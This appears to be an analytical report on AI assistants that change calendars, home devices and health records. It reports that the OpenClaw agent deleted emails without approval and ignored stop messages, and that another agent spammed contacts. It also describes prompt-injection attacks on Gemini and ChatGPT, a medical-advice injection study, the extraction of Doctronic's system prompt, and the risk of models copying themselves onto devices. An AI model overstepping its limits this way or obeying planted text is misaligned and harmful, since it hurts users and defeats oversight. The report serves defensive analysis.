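Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improved classifiers stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Google made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. Users can also stop Gemini from reading any notifications, which blocks this route whatever the attacker writes. Classifiers are probabilistic and can miss attacks. Yair doubts that such fixes are enough while one model receives both the system's instructions and everyone else's text, because an attacker then only has to look legitimate.

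### A calendar event that leaks the calendar

The security company Miggo found another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations, which became public in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how the attacker planted text in the invitation's description that took effect when the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event that the attacker could read, and then gave the user a harmless answer.

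SecurityWeek says this happened "without user interaction", although the user did have to ask about their schedule. People ask that so often that the difference hardly matters in practice.

The attack used write access to steal data. Blocking links and images would not have stopped it, because the data never left the calendar system. Google's rule that Gemini may not invite guests might not have helped either if the attacker could already see the user's ordinary events (as colleagues often can). To prevent this, an assistant would have to treat creating an event as a possible way of sending data out, at least on a shared calendar.

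Miggo's planted text also asked for things a user might reasonably want, such as a summary of their meetings or a new event with notes in it. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases is unlikely to catch such a request, because the danger comes from who wrote it. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

### False memories in ChatGPT

ChatGPT had similar weaknesses when users connected it to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, also from January 2026, describes several attacks, most of which steal data. In the simplest, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions, which ChatGPT follows when the user next asks for help with their inbox. A variation collects addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server can send the same email to the user's contacts.

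Another attack changed ChatGPT's memory, the information about a user that it keeps between chats. After the user shared a file containing hidden instructions once, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connected services apart, but the researchers got around the restriction.

Radware's researchers also altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led it to give harmful medical advice. They report this in a single sentence, without saying what they changed or what ChatGPT advised. The result shows that false health information can lead to harmful advice even if no one changes a clinic's records. It does not show that an attacker could edit the health profile described earlier, because the researchers tested ChatGPT's general memory, which is separate.

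Radware reported a 100% success rate for an improved version of its attack but not the number of attempts. Bugcrowd, which handles security reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within days. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025.

**Demonstrated attacks that changed data or operated devices**

| Product and source | What the assistant changed | What the user had to do | Reported | Repaired |
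|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, invitation title (Nassi and colleagues) | Calendar events, lights, boiler, windows | Ask about events, then reply | 22 February 2025 | By August 2025 |
| Gemini, message notification (SafeBreach) | Lights, boiler, windows, memory, scheduled tasks | Ask for notifications, then say "yes" | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 |
| Gemini, invitation description (SecurityWeek) | New event containing private meeting details | Ask about their schedule | No date given | Yes, no date given |
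| ChatGPT, shared file (Radware) | Memory, including medical history | Share a file | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |

### What a demonstration can prove

Each of these attacks worked on a real product at a particular time. The demonstrations don't show how often ordinary users would fall victim, because the researchers chose the target, the device and the moment. SafeBreach, Miggo and Radware also sell security products, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger. But Google and OpenAI acted on all four reports, so the flaws were real.

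The demonstrations are even weaker evidence about the assistants of December 2026. An attack that opened a window in early 2025 should fail today if the repair still works. Yair's failed attempts are some evidence from outside Google that the first Gemini repair worked. For the other repairs, the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own statements. The 2025 videos therefore don't prove that an invitation can open windows now. Repairing one flaw doesn't end the problem, though, since Yair quickly found another route.

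There seem to be no published attacks of this kind on Siri AI or Amazon's Alexa+. This is only weak evidence that they are safer, especially for Siri AI, which is so new. Yair's second attack on Gemini became public more than nine months after the report to Google. A researcher who found a flaw in Siri AI in its first week might still be waiting for Apple to fix it before publishing.

### Has anyone done this maliciously?

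Nobody is publicly known to have maliciously used prompt injection to change a person's calendar, home devices or health data through an assistant. Google's security team said in August 2025 that it had not yet seen such attacks outside research, according to DIGIT. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection in general as "exceedingly rare". The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the notification attack before Google fixed it.

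Google is well placed to look for such attacks because it runs both the calendar that receives an invitation and the assistant that reads it. However, an attack like Miggo's can be hard to recognise because it consists of requests that any user might make. Victims may not recognise an attack either. Someone whose appointment disappears after they thank Gemini will probably suspect a bug or their own mistake, and may never find the invitation that caused it.

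Criminals may also have had little reason to try. Turning on a stranger's boiler earns them nothing, whereas stolen emails and passwords are worth money. Someone with a motive to target a particular home, such as a former partner or a burglar, would need to send only one invitation. Google would find this much harder to notice than a campaign against thousands of users.

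## Health data: experiments and early deployments

When an assistant "updates a health record", it may be changing any of four things:

- A provider's electronic health record (EHR) is the record that a clinic or hospital keeps and that its doctors work from.
- A phone's health store, such as Apple Health, collects readings from watches, scales and apps.
- A chatbot's health profile lists facts about the user for the chatbot to take into account.
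- A request to a clinic asks for something, such as an appointment or more tablets. It has no effect until the clinic's staff or software act on it.

ChatGPT can change only its own health profile, not a clinic's record or Apple Health. According to OpenAI, users can mark a medication from their synced records as no longer current, which is useful if they stopped a drug before their doctor updated the record. As a result, a difference between ChatGPT's list and the clinic's does not reliably indicate a mistake.

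### A wrong entry in a chatbot's profile

Suppose a user takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and omeprazole for heartburn. They tell ChatGPT that they have stopped the omeprazole, and it removes apixaban from their medication list instead. A week later, they ask ChatGPT which painkiller to take for a sore knee, and nobody at the clinic sees the question. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take apixaban, but ChatGPT may suggest it because apixaban is no longer on the list.

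A wrong entry can also affect conversations that aren't about medicine. OpenAI says ChatGPT can use connected health data anywhere in the app, for example to find a restaurant that suits an allergy. Conversations that use this data can create memories. If ChatGPT saves a mistake in both its memory and the profile, correcting the profile may not correct the memory.

Chatbots don't reliably question false medical information. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave several of them fictional cases containing invented medical terms, according to *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The chatbots often accepted the terms and described conditions or treatments that don't exist. A one-sentence warning that the information might be wrong reduced the errors. A wrong profile entry is probably harder to catch than an invented disease, because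 it usually names a real drug at a plausible dose.

An error can also reach the clinic if the patient brings a chatbot's summary to an appointment and the doctor copies from it. Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, warn of a "fragmentation of clinical truth", in which a patient's apps and records contradict each other. They propose labelling such summaries with the product that produced them, the data used and the date. Nobody has tested the proposal in a clinic, but a date and a source would help a doctor notice an outdated medication list.

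### What the 94.4% figure measures

In the best-known experiment on planted instructions in medical chats, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per model with planted instructions and three times without. The paper, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, appeared in JAMA Network Open in December 2025.

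Each conversation had six turns. In the third, the patient asked for a treatment, and the researchers' software added hidden instructions to that message. Some instructions used details of the patient's case to make an unsafe treatment sound reasonable, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment in its next reply.

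The attacks succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%). The models made an unsafe recommendation in four of the 108 control conversations. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted into the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

**Unsafe recommendations after an injection (Lee and colleagues)**

| Model | Scenarios | First recommendation unsafe | Still unsafe in the sixth turn |
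|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All 12 | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | All 12 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | All 12 | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thalidomide only | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Thalidomide only | 4 of 5 | Not tested |

Five doctors sorted the scenarios into three levels of harm. They rated red ginseng for diabetes as moderate and the opioid oxycodone for a severe cough as high. They rated thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy as extremely high because the drug causes severe birth defects. More than 90% of attacks succeeded at every level. The paper reports 33 of 36 for extremely high harm and 42 of 45 for high harm, but its list of scenarios implies that these two results are swapped. Correcting this hardly changes the percentages.

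The attackers in this study had an unusual advantage because their instructions arrived inside the patient's own message. A model is supposed to follow the user's message, but it has at least some reason to treat an email or a calendar invitation as untrusted. In the test of the three larger models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension. An extension that can rewrite the patient's messages can usually also rewrite the replies on the screen, so the attacker wouldn't need to manipulate the model.

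The study is therefore good evidence that these models gave dangerous advice when someone tampered with the conversation, but weak evidence about how they respond to instructions hidden in a stranger's email. It also tested only advice. The milder advice may be easier for patients to follow, because they can buy red ginseng without a prescription but not thalidomide. All six models are at least a year old.

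### Agents inside the clinic's record

Changing a clinic's record takes different skills from giving advice. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on these skills in a simulated electronic health record system, with 100 patients and 300 tasks written by doctors. Some tasks only require looking up information. Others require a change, such as storing a blood pressure reading, or checking a patient's potassium and ordering the right replacement dose if it is low. Code compares the agent's request with the correct one.

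In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest overall, at about 70%. It completed 85% of the tasks that only needed information but 54% of those that needed a change. *MedAgentBench v2*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a redesigned agent that completed more than 90% of the tasks. Even at a 98% success rate, 20 of every 1,000 changes at a hospital would be faulty, and a missing order lowers the score as much as an order for ten times the dose.

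The benchmark's tasks don't include hostile text, which a real clinic's agent could encounter. Armitage (2025), a GP, describes in *Prompt injection attacks* how an agent could help in general practice by processing incoming letters, arranging tests and booking appointments. Armitage mainly fears that an attack could expose a whole practice's records. But the agent could also arrange or cancel tests and appointments, and anyone who can get a letter into the practice's inbox could try to influence it.

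Epic, which supplies EHR software to many American hospitals, presented an assistant for patients called Emmie in 2025. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that the company was looking at agents to help hospitals manage care and reduce delays. An agent built into the EHR is safer in one respect, because it can work under the access rules and logs that already apply to staff, but its mistakes go directly into the record that doctors rely on.

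### Amazon's telephone agents

Amazon already sells agents that handle patients' calls to clinics. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reported in November that Amazon Connect Health can now book appointments, take refill requests and answer questions about parking in a single call. The agents don't give clinical advice, and they transfer urgent calls and frustrated callers to staff.

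*AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026) describes an agent that checks the caller's identity once against the electronic health record, after which the caller can switch between tasks without another check. When the agent books a visit, it must follow the hospital's rules about which patients may see which provider and for what. If ordinary code enforces those rules, a caller can't persuade the agent to break them.

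A single identity check is convenient, but an impostor who passes it can do everything the agent offers. One of the new functions resets the password for the patient portal, the website where patients read their records. An impostor who obtained a new password could read far more than the agent would reveal over the phone. A hospital can reduce this risk by sending the reset link only to contact details already on file.

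In Amazon's early results from UC San Diego Health, the system cut about a minute from calls that had averaged four minutes, and 30% fewer callers hung up before reaching someone. The company says this frees about 630 staff hours a week, which implies nearly 38,000 calls a week. Most of that time was saved on verifying patients' identities. Temple Health in Philadelphia has also used the system for verification since June and was only planning to add prescription requests in November. Neither hospital's figures show how often the agent books the wrong appointment or requests the wrong drug.

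### Whether to admit patients' own agents

Unlike Amazon's agents, which work for the clinic, a patient's own assistant may come from a company the clinic has no contract with. The booking service Zocdoc, which the Gemini app already uses, opened its platform to such assistants in October. In *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*, Hughes (2026) reports that agents must register and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel. Zocdoc's traffic from agents had grown nearly 30-fold since July. Its chief executive, Oliver Kharraz, called the decision a "contrarian move" because much of the industry is wary.

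Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, says hospitals, too, must either block patients' agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

Patients have good reasons to want their own agent. Americans in large cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, according to a survey that Kayser cites. A patient's agent could look for cancelled slots at several clinics and compare them with the patient's calendar. A hospital's agent usually has access only to the hospital's own schedule, so it can't do this.

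Hospitals also have good reasons to hesitate. An agent could reserve five slots and release four at the last minute, or cancel a scan because of a misunderstanding or a hidden instruction in an email. With registration, the hospital can identify which company's software made the request, which helps with investigating abuse and blocking bad agents, but registration doesn't show whether the patient wanted the cancellation. If the agent itself collects the patient's consent, a hijacked agent may report consent that the patient never gave.

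Zocdoc's approach suggests that hospitals have an option besides blocking agents or building their own. A hospital could let registered agents book freely but confirm cancellations directly with the patient, since a cancelled scan is harder to replace than an unwanted booking is to cancel. A text message wouldn't be enough if the same assistant can read and answer the patient's messages. A phone call would be safer for treatments such as dialysis or chemotherapy.

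### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilots let AI programs handle prescriptions, which goes further than letting agents send requests. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements for its pilots, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

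The first pilot began around the start of 2026 with Doctronic, a telehealth company in New York. Its AI can renew patients' existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

In October, Utah added three pilots, covering acne treatments, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI issue a patient's first prescription from a short list of skin treatments. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the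 programme, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

Physicians check less as each pilot advances. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the stages for Nolla.

**Physician review in two Utah pilots**

| Pilot | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | Approval of every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Review after the AI has issued the renewal | Random sample |
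| Nolla, acne | Approval of every prescription for the first 100 patients | Review afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

Accounts of Doctronic's second stage differ. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board that a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the AI issued them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. Reviewing every case could catch a mistake before the patient has taken many tablets, while a 10% sample would miss most individual mistakes.

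### What Doctronic's first results show

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

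Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question roughly 65 of them, and neither physician would accept about 22. Without review, those 22 would go to the pharmacy. The AI would refuse the other 280 requests, and if the physicians' verdicts apply to all of them, about 87 refusals would be overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would help some of the 87 patients but could also lead to more renewals that neither physician would accept.

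The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also work for Doctronic. They judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new kidney problem, they might not have known about it. Utah has started an independent review, which could avoid the one-sided second check and the reliance on company reviewers.

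In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody assessed them. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness. The state did not suspend the pilot, but it has since set up a working group with the board.

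Utah's main counterargument is that running out of medicine also harms patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. It also points out that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills without seeing the patient's full record. The memorandum admits that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may know their history.

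The dispute is partly about which patient data the AI can access. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. These records don't reliably include blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's note to stop a drug. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their electronic health records or book a free video appointment, but let them decline both. It argues that a strict requirement would add little safety, because the pilot already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

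That argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. A few pages later, the memorandum proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure tablet, and up-to-date laboratory values for patients on apixaban and two similar drugs. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. These changes are sensible, but they suggest that the original list included drugs for which the missing information matters.

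### The attack on Doctronic's chatbot

In January 2026, the British security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. The researchers got it to reveal its hidden instructions, including the date its medical knowledge ended, then gave it made-up announcements dated after that. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot accepted three times the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin as standard and repeated false claims about vaccines.

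Most of these changes disappeared when the session ended. The exception was the SOAP note, a standard summary the chatbot writes for a clinician. SC Media reports that the tripled dose could enter this note and go to a clinician for approval. This is the most worrying part of the test, because a busy clinician may trust a tidy summary more than a strange chat.

Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in the pilot. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Pavelle says the Utah system gets its list of medications from the patient's records, can only renew existing prescriptions and checks doses against outside databases. He says persuading a chatbot to write something "doesn't authorize a prescription". Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate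 system existed.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had known about such risks before the pilot began. It concluded in a later status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

Pavelle's main point is sound. OxyContin is a controlled substance, and if ordinary code blocks every drug that isn't on the permitted list, no conversation can make it available. Mindgard's attack also required the patient to deceive the chatbot, so it mainly shows how someone might seek drugs for themselves. But the reply doesn't settle whether false statements could enter the notes for a permitted drug. For example, a patient could hide a side effect to keep getting a medicine. Doctronic's handling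 of the report wasn't reassuring either. Mindgard says the company's support system twice marked the problem as resolved, the second time after Mindgard had warned that the flaws remained.

### From a wrong entry to a wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a doctor prescribes a patient in Utah 25 mg of chlorthalidone a day, ChatGPT saves the dose as 50 mg, and the patient later asks Doctronic for a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the checks on Doctronic's side.

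**Checks between a wrong medication entry and the dose**

| Step | Check | Who or what checks | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saves 50 mg | Notice in the chat after saving | Patient | Stops it if the patient reads the notice |
| Patient sends Doctronic a photo of the bottle | Image recognition reads the name, drug and dose | Software | Keeps it out of the renewal, because the label says 25 mg |
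| Doctronic queries Surescripts | Search for a newer prescription with a different dose | Software, then a physician if there is one | Confirms 25 mg |
| Doctronic interviews the patient | Questions about dose, side effects, other drugs and allergies | Software, relying on the patient's answers | May reveal it if the patient says 50 mg |
| Doctronic decides on the renewal | Review of the case | Physician, for every case at first and a sample later | May reveal it if the interview mentions 50 mg |
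| Pharmacy receives the renewal | Notice that it came from an AI | Pharmacist, who can refer it to a physician | None, because the renewal is correct |
| Patient takes the tablets | Label on the bottle | Patient | Stops it if the patient trusts the label over ChatGPT |

The checks protect the prescription well because none of them relies on ChatGPT's list. But a patient who receives the right tablets can still take two a day because ChatGPT gave the dose as 50 mg. Too much chlorthalidone can cause dizziness and dangerously low potassium. The next sign of the mistake might be the patient asking for more tablets when a 30-day supply runs out after 15 days.

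A missing entry can get past more of these checks than a wrong dose can. Ibuprofen bought in a supermarket doesn't appear in pharmacy records. If ChatGPT has deleted it from the patient's list and the patient reads out that list during Doctronic's interview, neither Doctronic's AI nor the reviewing physician will be told about it. For apixaban, Utah's memorandum proposes asking about painkillers such as ibuprofen before each refill. This is a better check than asking for a complete list because it prompts the patient to think about what they actually take.

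ChatGPT could also catch some of these errors before saving a new dose by comparing it with the synced clinic record and, if they differ, asking the patient to check the label. This would take the patient a few seconds.

### Insulin

A wrong dose of insulin can be dangerous within hours. Some people with diabetes already deliver insulin from their phones. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration cleared an app from the pump maker Tandem that can start a dose. Utah's pilot excludes all injected drugs, although Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add some diabetes medicines later. If it does, the AI would renew the prescription but not choose each dose.

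No approved pump appears to let Siri, Gemini, Alexa+ or ChatGPT deliver insulin. Trio, an unapproved open-source app that people with diabetes build and install themselves, has included an option to deliver a dose through an iPhone shortcut, which Siri can run. The user has to turn this on. Apple's plan to let any app offer Siri AI any action could give pump makers a similar option, if they and the regulators wanted it.

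A general assistant could also affect a dose indirectly, by recording the wrong number. People often calculate the insulin for a meal like this:

dose = carbohydrates ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (blood glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

Suppose a person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers their glucose by about 50 mg/dL. Their glucose is 200 mg/dL, their target is 100, and they are about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. They need 6 units for the meal and 2 to bring their glucose down to the target, or 8 in total. If an assistant logs the meal as 100 g and they use that number, they will calculate a dose of 12 units. The four extra units could lower their glucose by a further 200 mg/dL, twice their target level. Without sugar or medical help, they could lose consciousness.

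Insulin pumps let users set a maximum dose, which the pump enforces regardless of the number the app sends. This limit would stop a dose of 80 units, but not a mistaken dose of 12 units for someone who sometimes needs 15 for a large meal.

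## What has gone wrong in connected homes and with personal agents

Connected homes had faults long before assistants ran on language models. Around the start of 2016, a software fault drained the battery of some Nest thermostats and left the New York Times writer Nick Bilton in a cold house (Higginbotham, 2016, *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*). An agent operates a home through the same servers, accounts and devices, so their faults affect the agent too.

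### Strangers' garage doors

Home Assistant is free software that lets people control devices from many manufacturers in one place. On 6 September 2026, some of its users found strangers' garage doors in their list of devices. These users all had openers made by Genie, an American manufacturer, and connected through its online service, Aladdin Connect. The fault lasted about 18 hours, according to Botmonster Tech's *Genie cache bug leaked garage doors to random Home Assistant users* (2026), a technology blog's reconstruction from users' reports. One user with a single door counted 425 that belonged to other people, some named after street addresses.

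The blog attributes the leak to a cache, which stores recent answers so that a server doesn't have to recompute them. If a cache doesn't check which customer sent a request, it can give one customer's list of doors to the next. Users saw each stranger's doors for up to five minutes before another household's replaced them. Five minutes is also the default storage time in the Amazon service that Genie may have used.

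The count of 425 probably overstates how much a user could see at once. About 208 five-minute periods passed between the start of the fault and that count, so the count rose by roughly two doors per period. The user probably had a current view of one household at a time, along with a growing list of old entries.

Nobody has confirmed whether the strangers' doors would have opened, and testing this during the fault would have meant trying to open a stranger's garage. Home Assistant's *Aladdin Connect* page says the software can open and close doors as well as show their status, so users may well have had an active button for these doors. But even though the list of doors leaked, Genie's server could still have checked whether the account owned a door before accepting a command. It isn't publicly known whether it did.

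The users' own doors disappeared from Home Assistant at the same time, although Genie's phone app could still open them. The fault began shortly before midnight US Eastern time. Some people have Home Assistant close the garage every night, and that automation would have failed if it was scheduled to run after the fault began.

Botmonster Tech calls this the service's second leak between accounts in three years. Researchers had found other security flaws in a Genie conversion kit for older garage doors and in its Android app, according to Rapid7's *Genie Aladdin Connect Retrofit Garage Door Opener* (2024).

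### When the cloud goes down

Many home devices depend on a distant data centre even for simple functions. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted services around the world. AWS traced the fault to a hidden defect in the software that manages network addresses for one of its databases. The database problem lasted just under three hours, but some related faults continued into the afternoon in the United States.

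The outage affected smart beds made by Eight Sleep, which heat and cool the mattress. Some stayed at full heat, others got stuck in a sitting position, and one owner had to unplug hers, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. The beds had no offline mode. WDEF's *Amazon Web Services Outage Causes Smart Beds To Overheat And Malfunction* reports that Eight Sleep restored them all by 10 p.m. that day. The known harm was mostly lost sleep, but an overheated bed could be dangerous for someone who can't get out of it without help.

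Customers of Resideo, which makes thermostats and alarms, had much less trouble that day. Logging in to one of its apps could take 90 seconds or longer, but people could still operate their devices by hand and alarm messages still went out, according to Pingoru's *Resideo incident* (2025). In February 2026, another Resideo app had problems for more than four and a half hours, but the company told customers they could still control their heating at the thermostat, according to Pingoru's *Resideo Smart Home* (2026).

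Manual controls help only if someone is there to use them. When the pet-feeder company Petlibro had an outage in August 2026, some animals missed scheduled meals, according to TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026). People often buy these feeders because they will be out at mealtimes. Manual controls on a thermostat don't help either if the person at home can't operate them.

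It can be hard to tell whether an outage caused a cold house. In *Coldest Night of the Year*, a post on the customer forum of the heating-control company Tado, a user woke up to a freezing house with every device offline. According to Tado's documentation, a disconnected radiator valve should keep its last temperature setting, but the user's heating had stopped, and the cause isn't clear from the post.

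### Flaws in locks and garage openers

In November 2026, *A smart lock opens the front door* (Rojas, 2026) described eleven flaws in products from the Austrian lock maker Nuki. The flaws are real, but the security company NCC Group had already published them on 25 July 2022, in *Technical Advisory* (Romero, 2022). Nuki had learned of them in April 2022 and released patches for all of them on 9 June, about seven weeks later.

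Rojas's headline says that a stranger near the door could send an unlock command. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-32507*, an entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a narrower official description of the Bluetooth flaw, in which unprivileged accounts could send commands reserved for privileged ones. That sounds more like a guest exceeding their rights than a passer-by with no account. The researchers said other flaws could let an attacker open the door without the owner noticing. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying this was possible from the same Wi-Fi network as the lock or from Nuki's own servers.

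These were laboratory findings, and the patches should have removed the risk for anyone who installed them. The Nuki Smart Lock 3.0 needs software version 3.3.5 or later, and the 2.0 needs 2.12.4 or later.

The American company Nexx handled a similar problem much worse. The security researcher Sam Sabetan found five flaws in its products, which could have let someone open customers' garage doors from anywhere in the world. TechRadar's *Hackers can crack smart garage doors due to this embarrassing security flaw* reports that more than 40,000 devices were affected. According to *Hack and enter! The “secure” garage doors that anyone can open* (Ducklin, 2023), Sabetan reported the flaws to Nexx in January 2023, made no progress and went public in April. 9to5Google reported that Nexx then cut the devices' internet connection until an update was ready.

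Jalopnik's *Hackers Found A Bug That Remotely Opens Smart Garage Doors* reports that Sabetan opened only his own garage door. The 40,000 devices were vulnerable, but that doesn't mean anyone attacked them.

Doors can also open without an attacker. Konnected, which makes garage door controllers, told customers that an unexpected restart of the device had probably caused some spontaneous door movements. It released an update that records the reason for each restart. In another report, *GDO blaQ randomly opening multiple garage doors on build 1.5.7.7*, a customer says that a door opened at 12:31 a.m. and that an alert for the wrong door came more than three hours later. The customer's computer had been offline, so there was no log of what had happened.

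### Stolen passwords and a prying employee

Sometimes the devices work properly but the wrong person controls the account. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of failing to protect its customers' video. According to the complaint, intruders broke into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020. Many got in because customers had reused passwords that were stolen from other websites. In at least 20 cases, the intruder kept access for more than a month.

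Some of the hackers who watched people through Ring cameras also used the speakers to insult children and threaten families, and changed device settings. The complaint also describes an employee who, over several months in 2017, watched thousands of recordings from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

The Ring case is one of the clearest records of harm in connected homes, because a regulator investigated it and could obtain information the company would not otherwise have published. None of the harm required AI, since intruders needed only a working password and the employee already had access through the job.

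### Partners and former partners

Some people who control the devices in a shared home use them to frighten a partner. In a 2018 New York Times report based on more than 30 interviews, Nellie Bowles described victims whose air conditioning switched itself off, whose door code kept changing, or whose doorbell rang when nobody was there. Often one partner had installed the devices and held all the passwords. Some abusers kept using the devices this way after they had moved out.

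In the same year, an English court jailed a man for 11 months after he listened to his estranged wife through a wall-mounted tablet. The tablet controlled the heating, lights and alarm in the family home.

Abusers rarely need technical skill for this. Diana Freed and colleagues interviewed 39 survivors and 50 professionals for their 2018 study *"A Stalker's Paradise"*, which mostly concerns phones and online accounts. They describe a typical abuser as a "UI-bound adversary", someone who uses the ordinary buttons and settings of an account they can already enter. The abuser may own the account or know the answer to every security question.

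Removing an abuser's access can also be dangerous, because the abuser will notice and may retaliate. A victim who is planning to leave may therefore keep the devices connected. A victim in this position is unlikely to report a fault to the manufacturer, and the account's owner may be able to read or delete the device history.

### Agents that needed no attacker

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email and messaging. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest what to delete or archive from a crowded inbox. Yue had told it not to act without approval, but it began deleting emails in bulk and continued when Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to end the program.

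Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, where it behaved well. The real inbox contained far more text than the model could process at once, so the software summarized the conversation so far, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval.

The instruction was only text in the prompt, so nothing enforced it once it was gone. A deterministic safeguard that required the owner's approval for every deletion would have survived compaction. A stop button also needs to work outside the conversation, since an agent busy with one task may not act on a new message in time.

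Another user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, gave OpenClaw access to a messaging app. Bloomberg reported that the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and wrote to other contacts. Neither case involved an attacker, and the known harm was lost emails and annoyed recipients. The same failure in a clinic's messaging system or a shared family calendar could be more serious.

OpenClaw's users are mostly enthusiasts who accept more risk than the owner of a new iPhone would, so these cases are weak evidence of how often Siri or Gemini makes such mistakes. They do show that a trial with a small amount of data can miss a failure that appears only with a large amount. Someone who tests an assistant on a nearly empty calendar could, like Yue, see it fail on a full one.

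### A warning about household gadgets

In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small, freely available AI models might soon copy themselves from one household gadget to another, though no such outbreak is known. The company believes this "may be months away" for devices such as smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In Anthropic's experiments, cheap TV boxes could already run capable models, but unaided spread across such devices is still a prediction (Kovacs, 2026, *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*).

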